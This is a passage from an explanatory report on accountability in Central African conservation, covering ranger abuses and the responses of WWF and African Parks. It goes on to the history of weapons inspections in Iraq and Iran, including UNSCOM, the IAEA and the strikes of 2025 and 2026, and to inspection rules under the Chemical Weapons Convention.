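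The information was fairly easy to find. In June 2018 two lawyers went through the military prosecutor's files and learned that a court had convicted seven rangers of looting in 2016 and given them life sentences. None had gone to prison, and six still worked for the park. Eight rangers accused of murder, rape or torture also still worked there. The park suspended the six convicted rangers in July 2018.

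The best evidence on what the rangers did comes from an investigation that WWF paid for in late 2019. CODHOD, a Congolese human rights group, worked with the military prosecutor's office and conducted more than 50 interviews. It concluded that rangers and soldiers regularly tortured or otherwise mistreated people who entered the park to fish or hunt, and found clear evidence of murder in two cases. CODHOD also doubted one of the rape allegations, which makes its other conclusions more credible, though they are not verdicts. WWF kept the report private, citing victims' safety and the need to protect criminal investigations.

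By July 2020, a military court had tried only one of the cases the park had referred to prosecutors, which concerned the alleged group rape of four women in 2015. The judges acquitted five of the six rangers and sentenced the sixth in absentia to five years in prison. One ground for the appeal was that the court had called only one of the four women to testify.

When the panel's report was published in November 2020, WWF (2020) highlighted the finding that none of its staff had taken part in abuse and reaffirmed its commitment to local communities. Rainforest Foundation UK's *Excusing conservation wrongs?* (2020), a joint statement with other groups, objected that the panel had described years of failure without assigning blame. This objection is only partly fair, because the panel did hold WWF International, the Swiss headquarters, responsible for the Congo Basin offices. However, it identified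 the managers who shelved the Salonga investigation only by job title.

### Donors as a source of pressure

WWF's strongest means of pressure was withholding money, which it did at least twice in the DRC. In 2014 its Congo office heard that rangers in another reserve, Tumba-Lediima, had committed rape and extortion. WWF suspended its support until ICCN responded. A tribunal convicted two rangers of rape. In December 2019, after a fisherman's body was found inside Salonga, WWF International stopped paying the rangers' bonuses. It resumed payment two months later, once the case had gone to the military tribunal.

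Both suspensions seem to have helped move a case into the justice system. Neither did much to change the rules the rangers worked under, and by July 2020 ICCN had still not accepted WWF's code of conduct for them. Cutting off bonuses also punishes rangers who have done nothing wrong, and armed men with no other income may turn to poaching or extortion.

The US government, a funder of these groups, applied similar pressure. In 2020 the Interior Department withheld more than $12 million from WWF and other conservation groups over abuses by rangers, and in October 2021 a House subcommittee held a hearing on human rights in conservation. Knox (2021), testifying for himself and not for the panel, argued that the best way to conserve nature is to protect the rights of the people who live in it.

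Donors had been slow to act before then. Pillay and colleagues found that some sat on the projects' steering committees or heard about allegations directly from WWF's local offices. Donors had left compliance with their human rights standards to those offices, which often lacked the money and expertise to ensure it.

A donor also loses its influence when it stops funding. In 2025 the United States cancelled grants worth more than $8 million a year to African Parks, as part of wider cuts to foreign aid. African Parks found other funders and cut no jobs. Any conditions the US government had attached to future payments no longer mattered.

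### African Parks and the Baka at Odzala

African Parks had managed Odzala-Kokoua National Park, in the Republic of Congo, for about 13 years when the Daily Mail published allegations in January 2024 that the park's rangers had beaten, tortured and raped Baka people, who traditionally hunt, fish and gather in the forest. Mongabay's *African Parks acknowledges abuse by park staff in Congo* (2025) quotes one testimony: "Now there is only torture in the forest."

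The park's rules make encounters between Baka and rangers likely. Local people may live and hunt by traditional means in an outer zone that makes up 10% of the park. Another 25% has tighter limits on hunting, and people need specific permission to enter the remaining 65%. Someone looking for food can therefore commit an offence by going too far into the forest.

African Parks said it first learned of the allegations in mid-2023, from a letter that the advocacy group Survival International had sent to a board member. But Mongabay's *African Parks vows to investigate allegations of abuse at Congolese park* (2024) found that a Congolese civil society group had publicly accused the rangers of "acts of torture" in 2022. African Parks (2024) responded that it had checked its grievance register and so far found no record of an earlier notification. The lack of a record is weak evidence that it wasn't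 notified, because African Parks later admitted failures in its systems and promised to improve its record-keeping.

African Parks hired a London law firm, Omnia Strategy, to investigate. Omnia spent 16 months examining 21 allegations, including rape, torture and "unlawful killing", according to CP24's *African charity linked to Prince Harry admits abuses against Indigenous* (2025). On 8 May 2025 African Parks (2025) acknowledged that "in some incidents, human rights abuses have occurred" and said it deeply regretted the victims' suffering. It described the accused as "seconded eco-guards", meaning staff on loan to it, but accepted that its own systems had been inadequate, particularly in its early years at Odzala. It also stressed the pressure on the park, where rangers had seized more than 800 illegal weapons and 1,200 kilograms of ivory in 15 years.

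African Parks did not disclose how many of the 21 allegations Omnia upheld, and it has not released the full report despite repeated requests. It gave no reason in its May 2025 statement, but it did describe Omnia's findings as "advice" to the board. A lawyer's advice to a client is normally confidential, which may be why the report was withheld. Protecting witnesses would be another good reason, as WWF argued over Salonga. But the Pillay panel published a detailed account of the Salonga allegations without naming the victims, so African Parks could probably publish much more than it has.

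Secrecy did not help WWF either. In Cameroon it withheld two consultants' reports on abuse, partly for fear of bad publicity. Pillay and colleagues read the reports and found them far from completely critical of WWF, but the secrecy had made people suspect worse. Rainforest Foundation UK's *African Parks acknowledges multiple human rights violations* (2025) reports that a Congolese organisation is asking for compensation and accountability over abuses at Odzala. Outsiders can't tell who is owed what without seeing the findings.

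### The Batwa and Kahuzi-Biega

Another dispute over park access, at Kahuzi-Biega National Park in the eastern DRC, reached an international human rights body. The park protects gorillas in forests where Batwa hunter-gatherers had lived for centuries. A 1970 law created the park and banned people from living in it, and a 1975 law made it ten times larger. The Batwa's representatives say the state has evicted about 6,000 families since 1970. ABC News' *African Human Rights Commission condemns Indigenous groups' eviction to protect nature* puts the number evicted after the 1975 expansion at around 13,000 people.

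The Batwa first sued in the DRC. A district court ruled in 2011 that it had no jurisdiction, and an appeal court agreed. The Supreme Court received the case in December 2013 and still had not set a hearing date almost two years later. In November 2015 two organisations took a complaint to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the African Charter, the continent's main human rights treaty. The Commission found in *Communication 588/15* that the DRC had violated 11 articles of the charter. It adopted the decision in 2022 and published it in July 2024.

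The Commission asked the DRC to let the Batwa return, give them title to their land, and pay them royalties from business in the forest. It also asked the DRC to give Batwa priority for park jobs, including as guards, and to apologise publicly for deaths caused by rangers' abuse and by the evictions. It declared that conservation based on excluding Indigenous people without their consent was "no longer relevant", and that the Batwa had posed no danger to the forest's biodiversity.

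The finding on biodiversity is weaker than it sounds, because nobody challenged the evidence from the Batwa's representatives. The DRC never responded to the complaint, despite numerous reminders. The finding that the state took the land without consent is better supported, because the laws that created and enlarged the park are on record.

Enforcement has been the larger problem. The Commission declined to set an amount of compensation and referred the Batwa to the national courts, which had already turned them away. Clayton writes in *The first people of the forest still hunted* (2026) that the Batwa remain displaced and exposed to violence from rebels and militias. Rangers work amid the same conflict, and one at Kahuzi-Biega, Emmanuel Bahati Lukoo, argues in an interview in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) that people on the front line of wildlife protection deserve more recognition.

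The Commission hears complaints against states, so to use this route the Baka would have to bring a case against the Republic of Congo rather than African Parks itself.

### Whether complaint offices, training and new pay rules changed conduct

WWF launched a complaints process for its whole network in January 2016, but it had received no complaints by the end of 2017. WWF also opened its whistleblower hotline to outsiders, but using it required a telephone or email, which most people near the parks did not have.

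An independent human rights centre in Bayanga, in the Central African Republic, did better. It handled about 40 grievances between April 2016 and December 2019, and Pillay and colleagues recommended it as a model. Only five of those grievances concerned rangers, which could mean that rangers there behaved well or that people were afraid to accuse them.

It is difficult to make a complaint system independent of the charity that pays for it. The panel advised that money for Cameroon's complaint service should go straight to the groups running it, so that WWF would not appear to control them. African Parks has appointed an independent panel of African legal and human rights specialists to oversee its grievance system. In its 2025 statement, the charity assigned investigations of serious misconduct to an external adviser. According to ATC News' *Project Bomoko*, the person in that post, Makanatsa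 Makonese, also supports the independent panel and advises African Parks' executives. Investigating staff while advising their managers puts anyone in an awkward position.

Training is among the hardest remedies to assess, although the number of people trained is easy to count. In 2018 Salonga's managers put 102 rangers through courses that included a module on human rights, but the panel found the material very general. Makonese has since trained more than 70 senior leaders at African Parks. The African Commission also wanted training at Kahuzi-Biega, reasoning that guards had perhaps violated Batwa rights out of ignorance. Ignorance may explain violations of land rights, but rangers know without training that rape is a crime.

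Pay and patrol plans affect what rangers do each day. In Cameroon, WWF paid rangers bonuses for items they seized, which gave rangers a reason to raid houses without good evidence and neighbours a reason to make false accusations. The panel suggested paying for days on patrol instead. It also heard that when funding for two Cameroonian parks fell, rangers concentrated on forest clearings where wildlife gathers and clashed less with villagers, and that their work against poaching did not necessarily suffer. This is the most promising evidence of better conduct in the panel's report, although it rests on testimony. At Lobéké, a third park in Cameroon, a 2019 study found that Baka still described rangers as violent, though some said relations were becoming friendlier.

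Most evidence from after 2020 comes from the charities themselves. WWF's *Human Rights and the Environment Report 2023* (2024) uses 15 case studies to document how WWF carried out its response to the panel. The panel had asked WWF to appoint someone independent to review its progress publicly by the end of 2022.

African Parks says it has adopted all of Omnia's recommendations. In *Conservation Built on Human Rights*, it promises independent audits every year for three years, which could provide better evidence. Odzala went nearly two years without a full senior management team before it filled the last key posts in 2026, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026).

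In African Parks' own surveys, positive attitudes to its parks rose from 61% in 2023 to 69% in 2025, but these are averages across many parks and are little guide to attitudes at Odzala. The organisation's headline figures for 2025 also include 310,185 days of patrols, 25,000 snares removed and 395 schools assisted, but not the number of complaints against rangers, how many of those complaints investigators upheld, or how many rangers lost their jobs.

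## Weapons inspections and war in Iraq and Iran

Weapons inspectors depend on governments, much as parks depend on donors. A treaty or UN resolution gives inspectors the right to enter a site, but governments often lend them experts, aircraft and intelligence about which sites to enter. In Iraq, the United States used this dependence to spy on the country's leaders. The United States and its allies bombed Iraq and Iran while inspectors still had work to do there, and the inspectors then lost access to the places they most needed to see.

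### UNSCOM's powers and what it destroyed

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and its work on nuclear weapons. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the chemical, biological and missile programmes. It asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, to deal with the nuclear programme.

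In August 1991 the Security Council passed a second resolution, demanding "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted" access to any place, record or vehicle the inspectors chose. They could arrive unannounced, copy files and fly over the country. Iraq had no right to managed access, the treaty arrangement that lets a state shield anything irrelevant to an inspection. It had lost a war and was under a ban on oil exports, which the Council had promised in Resolution 687 to lift once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

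UNSCOM's basic method was accounting. For each type of weapon or ingredient, inspectors tried to work out

unexplained amount = produced + imported − used − destroyed

Inspectors could check production and imports against factory records and foreign suppliers' invoices. The amount destroyed was much harder to establish, because in the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed many of the weapons it was hiding and kept poor records. A few hundred missing shells could therefore mean a hidden stockpile or missing paperwork, and inspectors could not tell which from the calculation.

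Even so, UNSCOM achieved a great deal. By its own count, it supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents and over 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make them. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological weapons.

For four years Iraq denied that it had ever made biological weapons. Inspectors forced it to abandon that denial largely by tracing its purchases, which showed that it had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads. Kamel told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed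 all of these weapons on his orders. Inspectors had good reason to doubt him, though later evidence supported most of what he said.

### How the United States used UNSCOM to spy

UNSCOM had no intelligence service and little money. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying them. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane with American pilots, and several countries, including Israel, passed on tips or helped to analyse photographs.

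The arrangement became riskier in the mid-1990s, when UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq hid weapons materials. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, led much of this work. Iraq had used the security services that guarded Saddam Hussein to move and conceal the materials, so UNSCOM listened to those services' radio traffic. Anyone listening for information about hidden missiles would also learn how Saddam travelled and who protected him.

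In January 1999 the Boston Globe and the Washington Post reported that the United States had used this eavesdropping for its own purposes. According to Ritter, who had resigned the previous August, Washington took control of the operation in 1998 and stopped giving UNSCOM most of what it heard. In March the Washington Post's Barton Gellman described a second operation, which UNSCOM had not approved. US agents had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from the inspectors' monitoring cameras, and had used the antennas for nearly three years to intercept Iraqi military communications.

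Ritter had fallen out with both UNSCOM and Washington, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But Gellman and other reporters also had confirmation from US officials, who had little reason to invent an embarrassing story. The US government said publicly that its help had served UNSCOM's mission, and Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM from 1997, denied that he had let any country use it for spying. The interception is well established, but how much it contributed to American plans against Saddam Hussein is less certain.

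This function creep had serious consequences for the inspections. Iraqi officials had complained for years that inspectors were spies, which was partly true but also a convenient excuse. Gregory Koblentz (2018), in *Saddam versus the Inspectors*, argues that Iraq obstructed many visits to protect Saddam Hussein's security, and that inspectors took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Each further search of a palace or guard unit made both sides more suspicious.

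### The bombing of 1998 and the human cost of sanctions

Iraq also had less and less reason to cooperate. Resolution 687 had promised to end the oil embargo in return for disarmament, but in March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq disarmed. In October 1998 a new US law endorsed efforts to remove Saddam Hussein from power.

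That month Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM, but it backed down in November, when American bombers were already in the air. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams. He withdrew them on American advice, and the United States and Britain started four days of bombing on 16 December. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return. Politicians later often said, wrongly, that Iraq had expelled them in 1998.

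The target list casts doubt on the official purpose of the bombing, which was to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours. The military analyst William Arkin, writing in the Washington Post in January 1999, found that only 13 of about 100 targets had to do with chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Another 49 were regime targets such as palaces, secret police and guard units. Arkin wrote that American planners had benefited from an intelligence "bonanza" from UNSCOM. If so, inspectors who had entered those buildings to look for weapons unintentionally helped select them for bombing.

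Sanctions were meanwhile hurting people who had no say over weapons. The Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990. Salaries lost most of their value, and water and power systems damaged in the 1991 war lacked spare parts. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food, but Iraq rejected the terms, and a similar programme began only at the end of 1996. The Council and the Iraqi government are therefore both responsible for the suffering.

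The best-known figure for the harm done by sanctions on Iraq is probably wrong. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published a survey it had conducted with the Iraqi health ministry in the areas under Saddam Hussein's control. According to the survey, deaths before the age of five rose from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 per 1,000 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died from 1991 to 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. Campaigners often shortened this to the claim that sanctions had killed 500,000 children.

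Three large surveys after Saddam Hussein's fall found no such jump in child mortality, even though they asked about births in the same years. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq* (2017) that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 data to turn opinion against sanctions, and that child mortality had not risen much after 1990. Three separate surveys are unlikely to have all missed a doubling of child deaths. Sanctions may still have done harm, because a country can become much poorer and hungrier without its child death rate doubling, and child mortality might have fallen if there had been no sanctions.

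### UNMOVIC, the invasion and the missing stockpiles

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Its inspectors were UN employees, so no government paid their salaries. Blix let governments give UNMOVIC intelligence but insisted that they get none in exchange.

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until the United States threatened to invade. In November 2002 the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspectors returned that month. Before leaving in March 2003, they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had seen before. They found a small number of empty chemical warheads. They also found that a new Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud 2, had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests, and Iraq destroyed dozens of these missiles under supervision.

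Governments had also told UNMOVIC which sites to search. Blix later said that inspectors found something relevant at only three of these sites and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme and that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix said that many old weapons were still unaccounted for and that resolving the remaining questions would take "months".

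Blix's team still had the accounting problem that UNSCOM had faced, and he did not tell the Council that Iraq was disarmed. He refused to treat missing records as proof either of weapons or of their absence. The American and British governments were much less careful. They invaded on 20 March, two days after the inspectors left.

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country. Its final report, which Charles Duelfer presented in 2004, found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, ended its nuclear programme the same year and abandoned its biological programme by 1996. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, and had left his intentions vague partly to deter Iran. Soldiers later found several thousand old chemical shells and rockets,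 mostly corroded and all made before 1991.

Inspections and sanctions had therefore largely achieved their purpose years before the war. The invasion and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

### Inspections in Iran and the 2015 deal

The IAEA's inspections in Iran have a different legal basis. Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of their nuclear material. Each country declares its material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras so that they can tell whether anyone has moved it between visits. The IAEA calls this unbroken record of the material "continuity of knowledge". Its inspectors do not have UNSCOM's right to go wherever they like.

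Most of the dispute is about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations generally use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and weapons typically need about 90%. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, can produce either, so inspectors have to monitor the level of enrichment. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) recounts how the IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear work in Iran for most of the time since.

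Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. It also let inspectors monitor much more, including uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, which were important because any secret enrichment plant would need a source of uranium and centrifuges. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, a procedure would settle the matter within 24 days. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions.

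The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) cites this decision as a warning against leaving a working agreement without another plan. Critics of the deal fairly objected that its main limits on enrichment would expire after 10 to 15 years, but the withdrawal led Iran to break them sooner. Iran exceeded one limit after another from 2019 and began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021.

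Monitoring got worse too. Iran stopped applying the deal's additional inspection measures in February 2021. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) wrote in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that by that November, Iran's steps had left inspectors less able to detect equipment moving to secret sites. In 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras. Ordinary inspections of declared material continued, and in November 2024 the IAEA (2024) still described the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow as under regular inspection.

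### The IAEA's findings and the strikes of June 2025

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA sent its board a report on places where inspectors had found traces of undeclared uranium in Iran. The agency concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites as part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. A separate report showed that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had grown from about 275 kilograms in February to 409 in May.

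The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. At 60% enrichment, about 42 kilograms of uranium contains that much (25 ÷ 0.6). Iran was therefore adding nearly a bomb's worth each month, though it would still have had to enrich the material further and build a weapon. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

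On 12 June the IAEA's board voted that Iran was in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) recounts. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the ground for the attack. The vote gave Israel a useful argument, but it can't have caused the attack, since Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations months earlier.

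According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had also told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing that began that day made the visit impossible. They still don't know exactly where the plant is.

The United States joined the war on 22 June, dropping its largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz and firing missiles at Isfahan. The war lasted 12 days and killed about 1,000 people in Iran, by the government's count, and around 30 in Israel.

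The June 2025 strikes put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade production at the bombed plants, according to an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But bombing plants does not remove uranium that is already enriched. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. A year later he was threatening to bomb another suspected site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). The institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) had already named that tunnel complex as a possible place to rebuild.

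In late June Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes this to the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks and to fears for safety. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025. Iran still refused access to the bombed sites and did not account for the enriched uranium. The IAEA acknowledged that month that it had lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites, according to Iran Watch (2025). By then, Britain, France and Germany had restored the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal.

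### War and lost access in 2026

Early in February 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to go in and measure the material. On 27 February inspectors said they could not confirm the size of the stockpile at the bombed sites or that enrichment had stopped, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026).

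The United States and Israel attacked again the next day, while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors and stopped all fieldwork in Iran. In early June it was able to carry out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station (IAEA, 2026). The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) noted that three months of war, fought with the stated aim of preventing an Iranian bomb, had produced no major change in the IAEA's assessment of the nuclear programme.

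In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. It called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions (Associated Press, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but former officials who had worked on earlier talks said that verifying the uranium after such a long gap would be a "heavy slog" (Furlong, *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*). In July Trump declared the ceasefire "over" and American strikes resumed (RFE/RL, *US Strikes Targets In Iran Hours After Trump Vows To Hit 'Hard'*).

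On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in 20 years. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any resolution.

On the day of the vote, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that treaty law excuses a state when events make its obligations impossible to carry out (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He said the IAEA could hardly blame Iran for failing to admit inspectors whom the agency had withdrawn for safety. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that inspectors had long been ready to return and that nothing technical prevented it (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

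Najafi's argument is persuasive for weeks when bombs are falling. It is weaker for the eight months between the two wars, when Iran judged other sites safe enough to visit. Iran could also have told the IAEA in writing where the uranium was. But a country that expects more bombing has an obvious reason not to, because an honest declaration would also give an attacker the uranium's location.

Iran has made a similar point about confidentiality. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the IAEA that such information must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has not published proof that inspectors passed secrets to its enemies, but the UNSCOM case shows that this is possible.

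The last verified figure for Iran's 60% enriched uranium is 440.9 kilograms, from June 2025. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA would normally check such material every month. In November 2026 it again reported vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes much of the uranium is. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that inspectors fear Iran is moving some of it towards the undeclared location of the new plant. According to Yeung's *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* (2026), Israel believes that Iran has stored part of the stock at Pickaxe Mountain. Nobody outside Iran has publicly confirmed either account.

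Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 7 December that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged plants (PressTV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). PressTV is a state broadcaster, and Eslami has reasons to sound confident about rebuilding. The two sides were still exchanging strikes that week, and the United States was blockading Iran's ports (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

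### Whether threats of force made inspection work

Supporters of coercion have good evidence from Iraq. Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out for almost four years and admitted them when an American army began to gather on his borders. He destroyed the Al Samoud missiles while more than 200,000 troops waited to invade. After a smaller crisis in February 1998, Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said that diplomacy could achieve more when backed by force. Although Blix thought the invasion was a mistake, he accepted that the military build-up had got his team into the country.

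A threat of force can get inspectors into a country, but they still need information about where to look. UNSCOM used import records to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme, and a defection then forced Iraq to admit more. A threat of invasion is also hard to sustain, because governments cannot easily keep a huge army waiting in the desert for a year. In March 2003, Blix asked for more months of inspections, which conflicted with the plans of the army that had made those inspections possible.

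Threats achieved much less in 1998 than in 2002. Iraq gave way in February and November 1998, but each time it went back to obstructing inspections. One explanation is that it expected only a few days of bombing, whereas in 2002 it faced an invasion. Another is that Washington had made clear by 1998 that disarmament would not end sanctions, so Iraq had little to gain from cooperating. Both probably mattered, but the record does not show how much each contributed.

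The argument that threats worked in Iran rests mainly on the agreements of 2015 and June 2026. Israeli leaders openly discussed bombing Iran before the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted the closest monitoring in its history. But Iran was also under heavy sanctions, and it gained economic relief and acceptance of limited enrichment, so nobody can say how much the military threat added. The 2026 memorandum followed months of war and included a promise to dilute uranium, which Iran might never have made otherwise. But fighting resumed within weeks, and no inspector reached the bombed sites.

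The record supports the argument that a threat can open a country to inspectors if its leaders believe that cooperation will prevent an attack. This is narrower than the argument Trump made on 4 November 2026, when he said of bombing Iran that "long term, it's the only answer". Iran's leaders have little reason to believe that cooperation would prevent an attack. The United States left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying, and attacks interrupted negotiations in both 2025 and 2026. Iran now gives the threats as its reason for refusing to discuss inspections. This may be partly a pretext, but an attacker makes it an easy one to use by not offering a believable way to avoid attack.

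### Whether force destroyed what inspectors knew

Iraq after 1998 is the clearest support for the claim that bombing reduces what outsiders know about a country's weapons programmes. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that American agencies had no human source collecting information on Iraq's weapons programmes inside the country after the inspectors left. Analysts relied instead on old data and unreliable exiles, and in 2002 they told the president that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Four years of ordinary inspections might well have prevented that mistake and perhaps weakened the case for war, which relied on it.

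Iran looks even worse in this respect. In early June 2025 inspectors knew almost to the kilogram how much highly enriched uranium Iran had declared, but by the end of the month they no longer knew where it was. Even if they return, they will have to find the material and measure it again, and a shortfall could mean that bombs buried it, that Iran moved it, or that the records are wrong. Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 created the same difficulty.

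Iran and Iraq, however, had caused some of the loss of access themselves before they were attacked. Iran had removed cameras and restricted monitoring for four years before the first strike, so inspectors already knew little about how many centrifuges it had made. Iraq had ended cooperation weeks before the 1998 bombing. In both countries, the attacks turned a partial loss of access into a nearly complete one at the most important sites.

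Defenders of the 2025 strikes can reply that the main goal was to stop enrichment, not to keep track of the stockpile. Inspectors were accurately measuring a stockpile that grew by nearly a bomb's worth each month, but they had no power to stop its growth. The bombing stopped production at every enrichment plant known to be operating, and no comparable plant is known to have replaced them. Anyone who thought Iran was about to build a weapon could reasonably prefer an uncertain stock of 440 kilograms to a well-measured stock of 900. The argument is weaker if Iran had not decided to build a weapon, as US intelligence judged in March 2025, or if the negotiations under way before the strikes could have capped the stock.

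An earlier bombing also pushed a nuclear programme into secrecy. In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that the IAEA was due to inspect. Drawing on Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money than before. Inspectors learned its size only after the 1991 war.

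Only one use of force, the occupation of Iraq, produced reliable knowledge. It let the Iraq Survey Group open any building and question captured officials, and the group confirmed that the weapons Blix had been unable to find did not exist.

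## Legal limits on inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq accepted unrestricted inspections because it had just lost a war. Few other governments would agree to such terms, and the diplomats who negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted nearly every country to join, including those whose chemical companies had trade secrets to protect. The treaty came into force in 1997 and now has 193 members. It lets OPCW inspectors into private factories as well as army bases, but it limits when they may come, how long they may stay and what they may see.

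### Declarations and routine inspections

Each member must declare any chemical weapons or weapons facilities it has had since 1946, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. It must also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, including phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Other large producers of organic chemicals have to declare too, because their equipment could make weapons.

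Governments collect the data from companies and universities. British officials deal with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

Thresholds keep small users out of the system. A plant has to declare a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can visit only if it makes more than 200 tonnes. The OPCW chooses these plants by weighted random selection and gives the government five days' notice. Inspectors normally stay for 24 hours, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. At Schedule 2 plants, which pose a greater risk, they give two days' notice and may stay for four days.

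The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at plants that handled no scheduled chemicals in declarable amounts, and 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities.

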